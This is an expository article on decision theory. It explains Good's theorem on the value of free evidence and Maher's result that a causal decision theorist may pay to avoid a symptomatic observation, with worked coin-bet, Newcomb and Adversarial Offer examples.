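# Why causal decision theorists may pay to avoid free evidence: Maher's 1990 result

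## Good's theorem and the two decision theories

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of rational choice, can recommend against a free observation. This problem arises when the act of observing is itself evidence about the state of the world, and it disappears if the agent can control its future choices.

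Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Ayer imagined someone about to bet on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that and many other facts about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its evidence, and it is hard to see why the bettor should prefer the second. Good replied that choices based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this result in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and Leonard Savage had proved one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

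### The theorem and its proof

Good worked in Savage's framework, which separates what an agent can choose from what it cannot. A state, K, is a way the world may be that the agent's acts cannot influence, such as a hidden coin's lying heads up. The agent's credence in a proposition, c, is its degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. An act and a state together settle an outcome, and u(A, K) is the value to the agent of doing act A in state K. The expected utility of an act is the average of these values over all the states, weighted by credence:

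U(A) = Σ_K c(K) × u(A, K)

Free evidence is evidence that costs nothing to get and does not change what any later act would bring about. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, take "costs nothing" to exclude costs in time and lost opportunity as well as money, so the theorem does not imply that anyone should read everything on a subject before writing about it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography and who can find out the villain's name before choosing between them. Schwarz treats the case as a counterexample to the theorem, but the second condition in the definition given here excludes it, because knowing the villain changes what reading the novel would bring about.

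Now suppose that the agent can either choose from a fixed list of acts at once, or first learn which of several propositions is true, where exactly one of them is. Call any one of these propositions e. If the agent chooses at once, it takes the act with the highest expected utility, so choosing at once is worth

(1) max_A Σ_K c(K) × u(A, K).

If it looks first and learns e, it updates by conditionalization: its credence in each state moves from c(K) to c(K | e), the credence in K given e, which is c(K & e) divided by c(e). It then takes the act that is best by the new credences. Beforehand it does not know which e it will learn, so it averages over them:

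(2) Σ_e c(e) × max_A Σ_K c(K | e) × u(A, K).

Multiplying every act's score by the same positive number leaves the best act best. The factor c(e) can therefore move inside the maximum, where c(e) × c(K | e) is just c(K & e). Looking is worth

(3) Σ_e max_A Σ_K c(K & e) × u(A, K).

The value of choosing at once can take the same form. Since exactly one e is true, c(K) is the sum of c(K & e) over every e, and (1) becomes

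(4) max_A Σ_e Σ_K c(K & e) × u(A, K).

Lines (3) and (4) differ only in the order of maximizing and summing. In (4) the agent picks one act for all the evidence it might receive, and in (3) it picks an act separately for each possible piece of evidence e. If A* is the best act in (4), then the best act for any given e scores at least as high as A*, because A* is one of the options. The sum over every e in (3) is therefore at least as great as (4), which is Good's theorem. The two are equal only if a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the agent learns.

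Ahmed and Salow offer a comparison with taxes. A government wants to maximize total net income and has a menu of tax regimes. It could apply one regime to the whole United States, or it could apply in each state whichever regime is best for that state. Choosing state by state does at least as well in each state as any uniform regime, so it does at least as well in total.

### A coin bet

A quarter lies in a closed black box, and the agent has credence 0.5 that it is heads up and 0.5 that it is tails up. The agent may either decline to bet or bet on heads, winning 50 cents if right and losing 100 cents if wrong. A second quarter lies in a white box, and the agent may look at it for free. This second quarter matches the hidden one with probability 80%, whether the hidden one is heads up or tails up. The stakes come from a case of Maher's about a psychology experiment, which Dziurosz-Serafinowicz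 (2023) retells in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*. The 80% match and the values worked out below are illustrative, not Maher's. Utility is money in cents.

| What the agent has seen | Credence in hidden heads | Value of betting | Value of declining | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −25 | 0 | Decline |
| White quarter heads | 0.8 | +20 | 0 | Bet |
| White quarter tails | 0.2 | −70 | 0 | Decline |

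Without looking, the agent declines the bet and expects 0 cents. If it looks, it has an even chance of seeing heads or tails. It bets after heads, expecting 20 cents, and declines after tails. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 cents.

The theorem compares averages, weighted by the agent's credences before it looks, so looking can still turn out badly. One time in ten, the white quarter shows heads while the hidden one is tails, and the agent loses a dollar it would have kept by not looking. The theorem also allows evidence to be worthless. If the coins matched only 60% of the time, seeing heads would leave the bet with an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 cents. The agent would decline the bet whatever it saw, so looking would be worth exactly 0.

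### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a compact version of the proof and states some of its assumptions, including that looking does not affect the states and that the acts available afterwards are equivalent in their results to those available before. He illustrates a failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to make sure that it is.

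The agent must also know that, after looking, it will update by conditionalization and then choose the act that is best by its new credences. Skyrms imagines a violation of each condition. A prisoner expects a worm in his brain to make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser updates correctly but then picks the worst act. If either faced the two boxes, he would decline the bet after seeing heads and take it after seeing tails. By the agent's prior credences, looking would then be worth 0.5 × −70 = −35 cents, so an agent that foresaw this would be better off leaving the lid shut.

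Maher's result concerns a further assumption of Good's theorem, that looking is not evidence about the states. This is separate from the requirement that looking should not affect them. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence of a storm but does not cause one. Maher calls an act symptomatic if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. Savage's framework implicitly rules out symptomatic acts because, as Dziurosz-Serafinowicz observes, it takes acts and states to be probabilistically independent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explicitly lists this independence among the theorem's conditions.

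The proof uses the assumption at line (2), which takes the credences of an agent that has looked and learned e to be c(K | e). If looking is itself evidence, the agent has learned both e and that it looked, so its credence in K is c(K | e & look). Its later choice will be best by those credences, but they may differ from the credences it now uses to decide whether to look, so the later choice may not be best by the earlier ones. Schwarz calls line (2) "a hand-wavy shortcut" and says it is not an application of Savage's theory, because it never calculates the expected utility of looking as one act among others.

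### Causal and evidential expected utility

How much an act's value as evidence should count is the point on which the two main decision theories divide. Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs an act's results by the agent's unconditional credence in each state. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in 1965, weighs them by the agent's credence in each state given that the act is done. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, set the two side by side in essentially this form:

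CDT: U(A) = Σ_K c(K) × u(A, K)

EDT: V(A) = Σ_K c(K | A) × u(A, K)

If an act and a state do not fully determine the outcome, u(A, K) is an average over the possible outcomes. When no act is evidence about any state, c(K | A) equals c(K), so the formulas agree. This is true of the coin bet as it stands, and an agent of either kind would look.

The formulas lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor guesses the choice and fixes the contents of the opaque box, putting in the million only if the guess is that the agent will take that box alone.

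Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential theorist calculates that taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, and so takes one box. With these prizes, an evidential theorist takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. A causal theorist uses the same credence, p, that the million is there for both acts. One box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, for every value of p. Taking one box is a symptomatic act, meaning that it is good evidence that the million is in place but does not cause it to be there.

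Isaacs and Levinstein recall the philosopher David Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. They doubt that Newcomb's problem establishes this, because someone who wants to know how much utility an act would yield has reason to consider only the worlds in which the act is done, and the probability of K in those worlds is c(K | A). The right answer to the problem remains in dispute, but Maher's result does not depend on that answer, because the result concerns what follows for an agent that accepts the causal formula.

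That formula has the same form as Savage's, so one might expect Good's theorem to hold for CDT too. Skyrms argued that it does. One version of CDT, due to Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, uses conditionals such as "if I were to do A, C would follow". Bundles of these conditionals can serve as Savage's states, and the theorem carries over directly. Lewis and Skyrms had each proposed a more general version, in which an act and a state may fix only the chances of the consequences. For this version, Skyrms gave two conditions that together are enough for the theorem to hold. Learning e must not change the value of a consequence in a given state, or the chance of a consequence given the act and the state. Evidence that meets both conditions affects the choice only by changing the agent's beliefs about which state it is in.

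Skyrms concluded that the theorem holds for the most general form of CDT, though not for EDT. But neither of his two conditions covers what an agent learns from its own act of looking, which makes Maher's exception possible. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz confirms that CDT always satisfies the theorem when looking is not symptomatic.

### Sophisticated choice

An agent deciding whether to look at the evidence has to value an act whose results depend on what it does next. A sophisticated chooser does this by predicting its later choices. It starts from the last decision, works out what it would do there, and reasons back to the present. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz describes this method as arguably the most popular way to analyse sequences of decisions, and Maher uses it in his analysis. A myopic chooser, by contrast, ignores its predicted later choices, and a resolute chooser settles on a plan at the outset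 and carries it out even if it would by then prefer to do something else.

In the coin bet, a sophisticated chooser predicts that it will bet if the white quarter shows heads and decline if it shows tails. For this agent, looking is equivalent to adopting that rule, and it can value the rule state by state. If the hidden quarter is heads, the white one shows heads 80% of the time and the agent wins 50 cents, an average of 40. If the hidden quarter is tails, the white one shows heads 20% of the time and the agent loses 100 cents, an average of −20. Weighting each state by the agent's present credence of 0.5 gives 10 cents again. The agent predicts its choice using the credences it expects to have after looking, but values that choice using its present credences. In this bet, the later credences are the present ones conditional on the face of the white quarter.

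## How looking can count against itself in causal decision theory

In the coin bet as described so far, looking is not a symptomatic act, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to leave the white box shut. Ahmed and Salow stress that an observation may change an agent's beliefs about the events it is betting on, since that is the point of observing. In a case like Maher's, deciding to observe also changes those beliefs, before the agent has seen anything.

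### Professor Finkelstein's experiment

In Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's simplified version of Maher's example, a Professor Finkelstein runs a psychology experiment with the same two boxes and stakes as the coin bet. Finkelstein has already predicted whether the subject will look in the white box, and the subject knows from earlier experiments that his predictions are reliable. If he predicted that the subject would look, he left the quarter in the black box heads up.

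The quarter is therefore in place before the subject decides anything, and looking in the white box cannot move it. But looking is evidence that Finkelstein predicted the subject would look, and so evidence of heads.

To add Finkelstein to the coin bet, suppose that his predictions are right 90% of the time, whatever the agent does, and that he leaves the hidden quarter tails up if he predicts that the agent will not look. The agent's credence in hidden heads is then 0.9 given that it looks and 0.1 given that it does not. If it thinks it is equally likely to look or not, its overall credence in heads is still 0.5. The white quarter still matches the hidden one 80% of the time.

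An agent that looks now has two pieces of evidence, the face of the white quarter and the fact that it looked. If the white quarter shows heads, its credence in hidden heads is

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97,

and if the white quarter shows tails, it is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

The agent bets in both cases, because betting is worth more than declining whenever the credence in heads is above two thirds. An agent that does not look has credence 0.1 in heads, so it declines.

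A sophisticated chooser foresees all this, so for them looking amounts to betting and not looking amounts to declining. CDT evaluates both options at the agent's present credence of 0.5. Betting is then worth −25 cents and declining is worth 0, so CDT recommends against the free look. The agent would also pay up to 25 cents to keep the white box shut, provided that paying counts as not looking for the purposes of Finkelstein's prediction.

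The agent worries that looking would mislead it. If the hidden quarter is tails up, looking will not change that, but it will convince the agent that the quarter is probably heads up, and the agent will lose a dollar as a result. If the quarter is heads up, looking will win the agent 50 cents that it would otherwise miss. At even odds, the risk of losing a dollar outweighs the chance of winning 50 cents.

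### Two sets of weights

The agent decides whether to look using its present credences, but it will choose its bet using the credences it has after looking. L stands for looking. The table shows the bet's value after each face of the white quarter, calculated with each set of credences. The present credences are conditional on the face but leave out the evidence that the act of looking provides, so they give the same values as in the original coin bet.

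| White quarter | Credence in heads when betting | Value of the bet then | Credence in heads by present weights | Value of the bet by present weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.97 | +46 | 0.8 | +20 |
| Tails | 0.69 | +4 | 0.2 | −70 |

By its present credences, the agent would do best to bet after heads and decline after tails, for an expected gain of 10 cents. But it predicts that it will bet after tails too, and by the same credences, betting either way has an expected loss of 25 cents.

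In general, an agent that has looked and learned e picks the act A that maximizes

Σ_K c(K | L) × c(e | K & L) × u(A, K).

The first two factors are proportional to its new credence in K, by Bayes's theorem. Call the act it picks B_e. Before looking, CDT values the look at

U(L) = Σ_e Σ_K c(K) × c(e | K & L) × u(B_e, K).

The two lines weight the states differently, by c(K | L) in the first and by c(K) in the second. Good's proof requires the weights to be the same. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz expresses the difference as a ratio, c(K) divided by c(K | L). In the coin bet, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for heads and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for tails. The agent therefore gives a possible loss five times as much weight when deciding whether to look as when betting.

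An agent who follows CDT refuses to look exactly when U(L) is lower than the value of the act they would choose without looking, calculated with their present credences. The most they would pay to avoid the evidence is the difference between these two values.

Looking can be symptomatic without meeting this condition. If Finkelstein's accuracy were 60%, as in the first version of Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's retelling, the agent's credence in heads would be 0.86 after a white head and 0.27 after a white tail. The agent would bet only after a white head, as its present credences recommend, and looking would still be worth 10 cents. If the agent is equally likely to look or not, this remains true until Finkelstein's accuracy passes 8/9 (about 89%). Above that, the evidence from looking outweighs a white tail, and the value of looking drops to −25 cents.

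In the main example the agent ignores what it sees, which might suggest that CDT refuses only evidence that is too weak to affect the decision. Changing the white quarter shows otherwise. Suppose that it shows heads 90% of the time when the hidden quarter is heads up and 50% of the time when the hidden quarter is tails up, with Finkelstein's accuracy back at 90%. After looking, the agent's credence in hidden heads is 0.94 if the white quarter is heads and 0.64 if it is tails. The second figure is just below two thirds, so the agent bets after heads and declines after tails. By its present credences, that rule is worth

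0.5 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = −2.5 cents.

A CDT agent again refuses to look, although the evidence would determine whether it bets. By the present weights, a white head raises the credence in hidden heads only from 0.5 to 0.64, which is too low to justify a bet. The agent predicts that it would bet anyway, because by then it would also count the look itself as evidence.

### Skyrms's theorem

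Skyrms's statement that Good's theorem holds for CDT is compatible with these refusals because his proof, like Good's, assumes that looking is not itself evidence about the states. The coin bet with Finkelstein does satisfy Skyrms's two conditions, because 50 cents is worth the same whatever the white quarter shows, and the hidden quarter and the bet together determine the payoff.

This assumption is easier to see in the more general version of the theorem, which Skyrms proves for cases where no single proposition captures what the agent learns. This version requires the agent's present credence in each state to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. The coin bettor's present credence in heads is 0.5, but supposing it looks, the average of its later credences is 0.9. Looking therefore violates the requirement, so the theorem does not apply.

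This can happen to a coherent bettor. If it does not look, its later credence in heads will be 0.1, and if it is equally likely to look or not, 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5. Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) uses the same averaging to show that under CDT the present value of an act equals the expectation of its future value. In the coin bet, betting is worth −25 cents now. It will be worth 35 cents on average if the bettor looks and −85 cents if it does not, which also average to −25. The equality therefore holds when the average covers both looking and not looking. But an agent deciding whether to look has to consider the two separately, and the equality fails for each.

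Arntzenius supports this equality with an analogy. Suppose a friend who started with the same beliefs and desires as you has since learned something more. The friend may not tell you what it is but may advise you how to act. You should surely take the advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend. The coin bettor's future self knows everything the bettor knows now, yet the bettor would pay to prevent that self from choosing on its extra knowledge. That knowledge includes the fact that it looked. The bettor agrees that this fact is evidence of heads, but thinks that looking would create the evidence without making heads any more likely.

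### The agent's credence that it will look

So far the agent has thought itself as likely to look as not. This matters to the verdict, because an agent that expects to look also expects Finkelstein to have predicted it. If p is its credence that it will look, its credence in heads is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Looking still leads to betting no matter what the white quarter shows, so looking is worth 120p − 85 cents. Not looking still leads to declining the bet, so it is worth 0.

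| Credence that it will look | Credence in heads | Value of looking | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −85 | Do not look |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | −55 | Do not look |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −25 | Do not look |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | +5 | Look |
| 1 | 0.9 | +35 | Look |

CDT switches to recommending looking when p passes 85/120, or about 0.71, because the credence in heads then passes two thirds. The face of the white quarter still makes no difference to the bet, but the agent now thinks that betting is a good idea and predicts that it will bet if it looks and decline otherwise.

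Two agents could therefore agree about the coins, the payoffs and Finkelstein's accuracy and still receive opposite advice, because they began with different guesses about whether they would look. Deliberation tends to widen the gap. Skyrms describes deliberation as a feedback process in which an agent that comes to favour an act grows more confident that it will do it, and then recalculates. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.5 that it will look finds that looking is worth −25 cents, so it becomes less confident that it will look. This lowers its credence in heads and makes looking seem even worse. An agent that starts at 0.75 moves the other way, and each ends up confident that it will make the choice that seemed better at the start.

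### Is looking ratifiable?

Some causal theorists respond to such feedback by requiring that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Skyrms thought that this requirement nearly follows from CDT, because knowing what one is about to do is free information, and by Good's theorem one should use free information.

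To state the requirement exactly, write N for not looking, and let

U(A | B) = Σ_K c(K | B) × u(A, K)

be the causal expected utility of act A on the supposition that the agent does B. Looking is ratifiable if U(L | L) is at least as great as U(N | L), and not looking is ratifiable if U(N | N) is at least as great as U(L | N).

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proved that looking at free evidence is always ratifiable when the alternative is not looking, even if looking is symptomatic. The proof applies Good's theorem to the credences the agent has on the supposition that it looks. Call these c_L, so that c_L(K) is c(K | L). An agent that looks and learns e ends up with credence c(K | e & L), which equals c_L(K | e). It therefore makes its later choice using c_L updated on the evidence, as Good's proof requires. So, judged by c_L, looking is worth at least as much as any single act the agent could choose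 without the evidence. One of those acts is the one it would in fact choose if it did not look, so U(L | L) is at least as great as U(N | L).

The proof assumes that the later acts are not symptomatic. If placing the bet were further evidence about the hidden quarter, the agent's credences would shift again as it bet, and the original problem would recur at that step. The theorem does not depend on the paper's numerical example of a refusal by CDT, whose figures appear to be inconsistent. The example puts the agent's credence in heads given looking at 0.9. But the agent is equally likely to look or not, and its credence in heads is 0.5 both overall and given not looking, so its credence given looking must also be 0.5. The stated posteriors of 0.8 and 0.4, at even odds, would instead make that credence 0.6.

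The top and bottom rows of the last table show how the theorem applies to the coin bet. Supposing that the agent looks, looking is worth 35 cents and not looking is worth 0, so looking is ratifiable. Supposing that it does not look, looking is worth −85 cents and not looking is worth 0, so not looking is ratifiable too. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz works with a minimal rule called principled ratificationism, which forbids only acts that are not ratifiable. In the main example, this rule permits looking but does not require it.

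The rule can require looking if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose that the two quarters match 99% of the time. An agent that looks and sees tails then has a credence of only 0.08 in hidden heads, so it declines, and it bets only if it sees heads. On the supposition that the agent does not look, its credence in heads is 0.1, and looking is worth

0.1 × 0.99 × 50 − 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 4.05 cents.

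This is more than the 0 cents from not looking, so not looking is no longer ratifiable. With the other figures unchanged, this happens whenever the match rate is above about 95%.

Plain CDT would also look in this case, since at even odds looking is worth about 24 cents. The agreement is no accident. An agent's present credence in each state is an average of its credence given L and its credence given N, weighted by how likely it thinks each act is. The causal expected utility of looking is therefore an average in the same way:

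U(L) = c(L) × U(L | L) + c(N) × U(L | N),

and the same holds for U(N). By the theorem, looking is at least as good as not looking on the supposition that the agent looks. If not looking is not ratifiable, looking is also better on the supposition that the agent does not look. It then comes out ahead in the average, and CDT recommends it.

Whenever CDT refuses free evidence, refusing is ratifiable. A causal theorist who first ruled out unratifiable acts, and then chose the remaining act with the highest causal expected utility, would still pay to keep the white box shut. The theorem removes the objection to looking only for someone who treats all ratifiable acts as equally permissible, and so gives up CDT's way of choosing between them.

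Requiring ratifiability also causes trouble in other problems, because sometimes no act is ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz cites a case of Andy Egan's in which you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. You are fairly sure that you are not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. If you press it, you are probably a psychopath and about to kill yourself, so you would do better to refrain. If you refrain, you are probably not a psychopath, so you would do better to press. Principled ratificationism therefore forbids both acts, even though refraining seems clearly better.

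Skyrms discusses a similar case without the threat of death, in which a demon who predicts well has put money under whichever of two boxes she expects you not to choose. The prize is $1,000 under box A or $1,100 under box B. Whichever box you settle on, you have reason to think the money is under the other one. Some causal theorists reply that you should choose at random, but the demon can penalize that too. Skyrms concludes that deliberation that may never end in a decision is not free, so Good's theorem does not support it, and it can be rational under CDT to pick a box at once.

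Other versions of ratificationism aim to avoid such dilemmas, for example by treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz leaves open whether these versions would also always permit an agent to look.

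## Predicting and controlling one's later choices

With Finkelstein making predictions, the coin bettor refuses a free look because it expects to bet whatever the white quarter shows. It would look if it could rely on itself to bet only after white heads. In his abstract, Maher says CDT may recommend against its own use for later choices. If an agent knows it will use CDT for those choices anyway, CDT may favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem and refusing free evidence. But if the agent can control its later choices, CDT never recommends against a free observation.

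### CDT against its own later use

An agent that looks in the white box could follow any of four plans. The table gives each plan's value in cents, first using the agent's credence in hidden heads before it decides (0.5), and then using its credence after it decides to look but before it sees the white quarter (0.9).

| Plan after looking | Value at credence 0.5 | Value at credence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
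| Bet only after white heads | +10 | +34 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet | −25 | +35 |
| Bet only after white tails | −35 | +1 |

Beforehand, the best plan is to bet only after white heads. Once the agent has decided to look, always betting is better by one cent, so an agent following CDT will bet each time. By its earlier credences, always betting is 35 cents worse than the best plan. So before the agent looks, CDT recommends that it choose its bet by some method other than CDT if it can.

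In advance, a causal decision theorist would approve of a rule of updating on the face of the white quarter and ignoring the fact of having looked. Switching to EDT after looking would not help. Placing the bet is not evidence about the hidden quarter, so an evidential decision theorist who had looked would also bet every time.

The bettor would pay up to 10 cents for a device that let it look and then made it follow the best plan. If the white quarter came up tails, the bettor would pay nearly 4 cents to switch the device off, because its credence in hidden heads would be 0.69.

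Skyrms discusses a more familiar reason for restricting one's later choices. Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to stop him believing that the rocks are dangerous, so he arranges to be unable to act on his new opinion. He does not regard the change as learning, because even supposing that he will come to think the rocks safe, he now thinks them dangerous. The coin bettor, by contrast, wants to restrain a later self whose beliefs it considers perfectly reasonable. Supposing that it looks and sees white tails, its credence in hidden heads is already 0.69, the same as it would be after looking.

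### Why a causal theorist might take one box

The same kind of prediction can lead a causal theorist to take one box. In this example, whose figures are illustrative and not Maher's, a Newcomb predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the million is in the opaque box. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent may bet that the box is empty. The agent wins $1,000 if the box is empty and loses $10,000 if it is not. The predictor predicted only the choice of boxes, so the bet is not symptomatic.

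An agent that has taken both boxes is 99% sure that the opaque box is empty. The bet is then worth 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $10,000 = $890, so the agent accepts it. An agent that has taken one box is 99% sure that the million is there, so it declines the bet. A sophisticated chooser foresees both responses before choosing.

| Course of action | Million is there | Box is empty | Value at credence 0.5 |
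|---|---|---|---|
| One box, then decline | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes, then accept | $991,000 | $2,000 | $496,500 |
| Both boxes, then decline | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

At a credence of 0.5, the bet has an expected loss of $4,500, which outweighs the extra $1,000 from the transparent box. CDT therefore recommends taking one box.

The usual causal argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. That argument fails here because, if the million is there, an agent that takes both boxes and then bets does worse than if it had taken one. The agent takes one box to avoid becoming confident enough to make a bet that it now considers bad, not because one-boxing is evidence that the million is there, which would be an evidential theorist's reason. If it could commit to declining the bet, it would take both boxes.

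As in the coin bet, CDT's recommendation depends on what the agent expects to do. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking both boxes and betting is worth $2,000 − $11,000p more than taking one. One-boxing is therefore worth more when p is above 2/11, or about 0.18. An agent that is sure it will take both boxes has a credence of 0.01 that the million is there, so CDT recommends taking both.

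*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes how a bookmaker could exploit the same shift in credence by offering one bet along with the choice and another immediately afterwards. Suppose the agent, while taking both boxes, can pay $490 for a ticket worth $1,000 if the million is there. At a credence of 0.5 the ticket seems worth $500, so the agent buys it. A moment later the ticket seems worth $10, and the agent sells it back for $20, losing $470 whatever the box contains. But a sophisticated chooser that expected the second offer would not buy the ticket, so this version works only if that offer is a surprise, whereas the one-boxing example involves no surprise.

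### Free evidence with commitment

Commitment is the power to fix now what one will do later on each possible piece of evidence. To prove that it restores Good's theorem, let f be a plan that assigns an act, f(e), to every piece of evidence e that the agent might receive. L again stands for looking. The causal expected utility of looking and following the plan is

U(L, f) = Σ_K c(K) × Σ_e c(e | K & L) × u(f(e), K).

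For any act A that the agent could choose without looking, there is a plan to do A whatever it learns. Under that plan, u(f(e), K) is u(A, K) for every e. The probabilities c(e | K & L) add up to 1 within each state, so the formula becomes

U(L, f) = Σ_K c(K) × u(A, K) = U(A).

Looking and then doing A whatever one sees is therefore worth exactly as much as doing A without looking. The plans available after looking include a plan like this for every act available without looking, so the best plan is worth at least as much as the best act.

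The proof requires the evidence to be free, because looking must not change u(A, K). But the proof does not use c(K | L), so it holds however strongly looking indicates one state or another. It also does not require the agent to choose later by its updated credences, since the agent has already settled what to do.

Avoiding a loss takes less control than the definition of commitment suggests. The agent only needs to be able to hold itself to the act it would have chosen without looking. A coin bettor that could hold itself to never betting would have no reason to refuse to look, but no reason to look either. To gain the 10 cents, it must be able to make its bet depend on the white quarter.

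### Making an act depend on an answer

Ahmed and Salow use the same comparison of menus to defend what they call Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so for free. Suppose someone is going to bet on heads or tails and can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. There are four options: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if not, and the reverse. These include the original two bets, so the best of the four is at least as good as the better of the two. The argument requires only that preferences be consistent enough for numbers to represent them, which is a much weaker assumption than expected utility theory.

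An agent can make a bet conditional on the answer without learning it. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that places a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the bettor may never find out. The coin bettor could use a similar machine that read the white quarter and bet only if it was heads. At a credence of 0.5, this would be worth 10 cents, even if Finkelstein counted using the machine as looking.

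Looking before choosing is often a way to make an act depend on the answer to a question, but Ahmed and Salow identify two assumptions behind this. The first is that the observation gives the complete answer to some question. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same result as choosing in advance among all the ways the act could depend on it. Their own counterexamples involve inexact observations, which break the first assumption, and preferences that violate expected utility theory, which break the second.

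Symptomatic looking can also violate the second assumption. Looking tells the agent whether the white quarter is heads or tails, so it does answer a question. But the agent would choose in advance to bet only after white heads, and if it looks it will bet either way. Ahmed and Salow note that expected utility theory rules out this mismatch if, on learning an answer, an agent prefers the acts it already preferred conditional on that answer. The coin bettor does not meet this condition, because after white tails it will prefer a bet that is unfavorable by its present weights.

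*Learning the Value of Value Learning* lists both dynamic consistency and the independence of acts and states as conditions of Good's theorem. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that an agent's later choices agree with the plans it makes now. In the coin bet, dynamic consistency fails because acts and states are not independent. Commitment doesn't remove the dependence between looking and the hidden quarter, but it prevents that dependence from affecting the bet.

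### The Adversarial Offer

A CDT agent may also pay to avoid a choice when no evidence is offered. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller with two boxes, each priced at $1. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and both she and the buyer believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer has no way to randomize that the seller cannot predict.

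Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying it loses 25 cents on average, and an evidential theorist buys nothing. A causal theorist reasons that the boxes are already filled and that at least one contains money, since the seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both. The buyer's credences that each box contains money therefore add up to at least 1, so one must be at least 0.5. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. Once the buyer has paid, he thinks his box is probably empty.

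In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and he cannot commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the 20 cents. He is then certain to lose money that he could have kept by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes.

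In Maher's coin bet, the symptomatic act is looking, and the bet that follows gives no further evidence about the hidden quarter, whereas in the Adversarial Offer the symptomatic act is the later purchase. On Monday the buyer treats that purchase as an event to predict, so he takes into account that the box he buys will probably be empty. On Tuesday he treats it as an act to choose, and CDT requires him to disregard what it indicates about the box.

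The seller's predictions do not need to be especially accurate. If she is right 60% of the time about which box the buyer will leave, she can put any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the predicted box. A causal theorist will still buy a box, and the seller will still profit on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any accuracy better than chance is enough, and that most people are at least somewhat predictable. An online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

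In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that CDT should not recommend buying a box. On the version he prefers, a choice must maximize expected utility by the agent's credences at the moment of choosing. No choice on Tuesday meets this condition, because a buyer who settles on one box has reason to want the other, and one who settles on neither has reason to think that both are full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end, he can expect a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, Schwarz finds it acceptable for a buyer who expects to buy a box to pay the 20 cents, since buying would be a mistake.

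This reply does not apply to the coin bet, because the choices in it are stable. Looking and not looking are both ratifiable in the main example, and deciding to bet gives the agent no reason to change its mind. A causal theorist of Schwarz's kind could therefore still refuse the evidence.

### Is this an objection to CDT?

Suppose the coin bettor, at a credence of 0.5, must either look or pay 20 cents not to. It pays, since it would pay up to 25 cents to avoid looking. It then declines the bet and ends up 20 cents poorer, whichever way the hidden quarter lies. If it had looked and declined the bet, it would have lost nothing. The charge against CDT is that the agent pays to avoid a loss that it could have avoided for free by choosing differently later.

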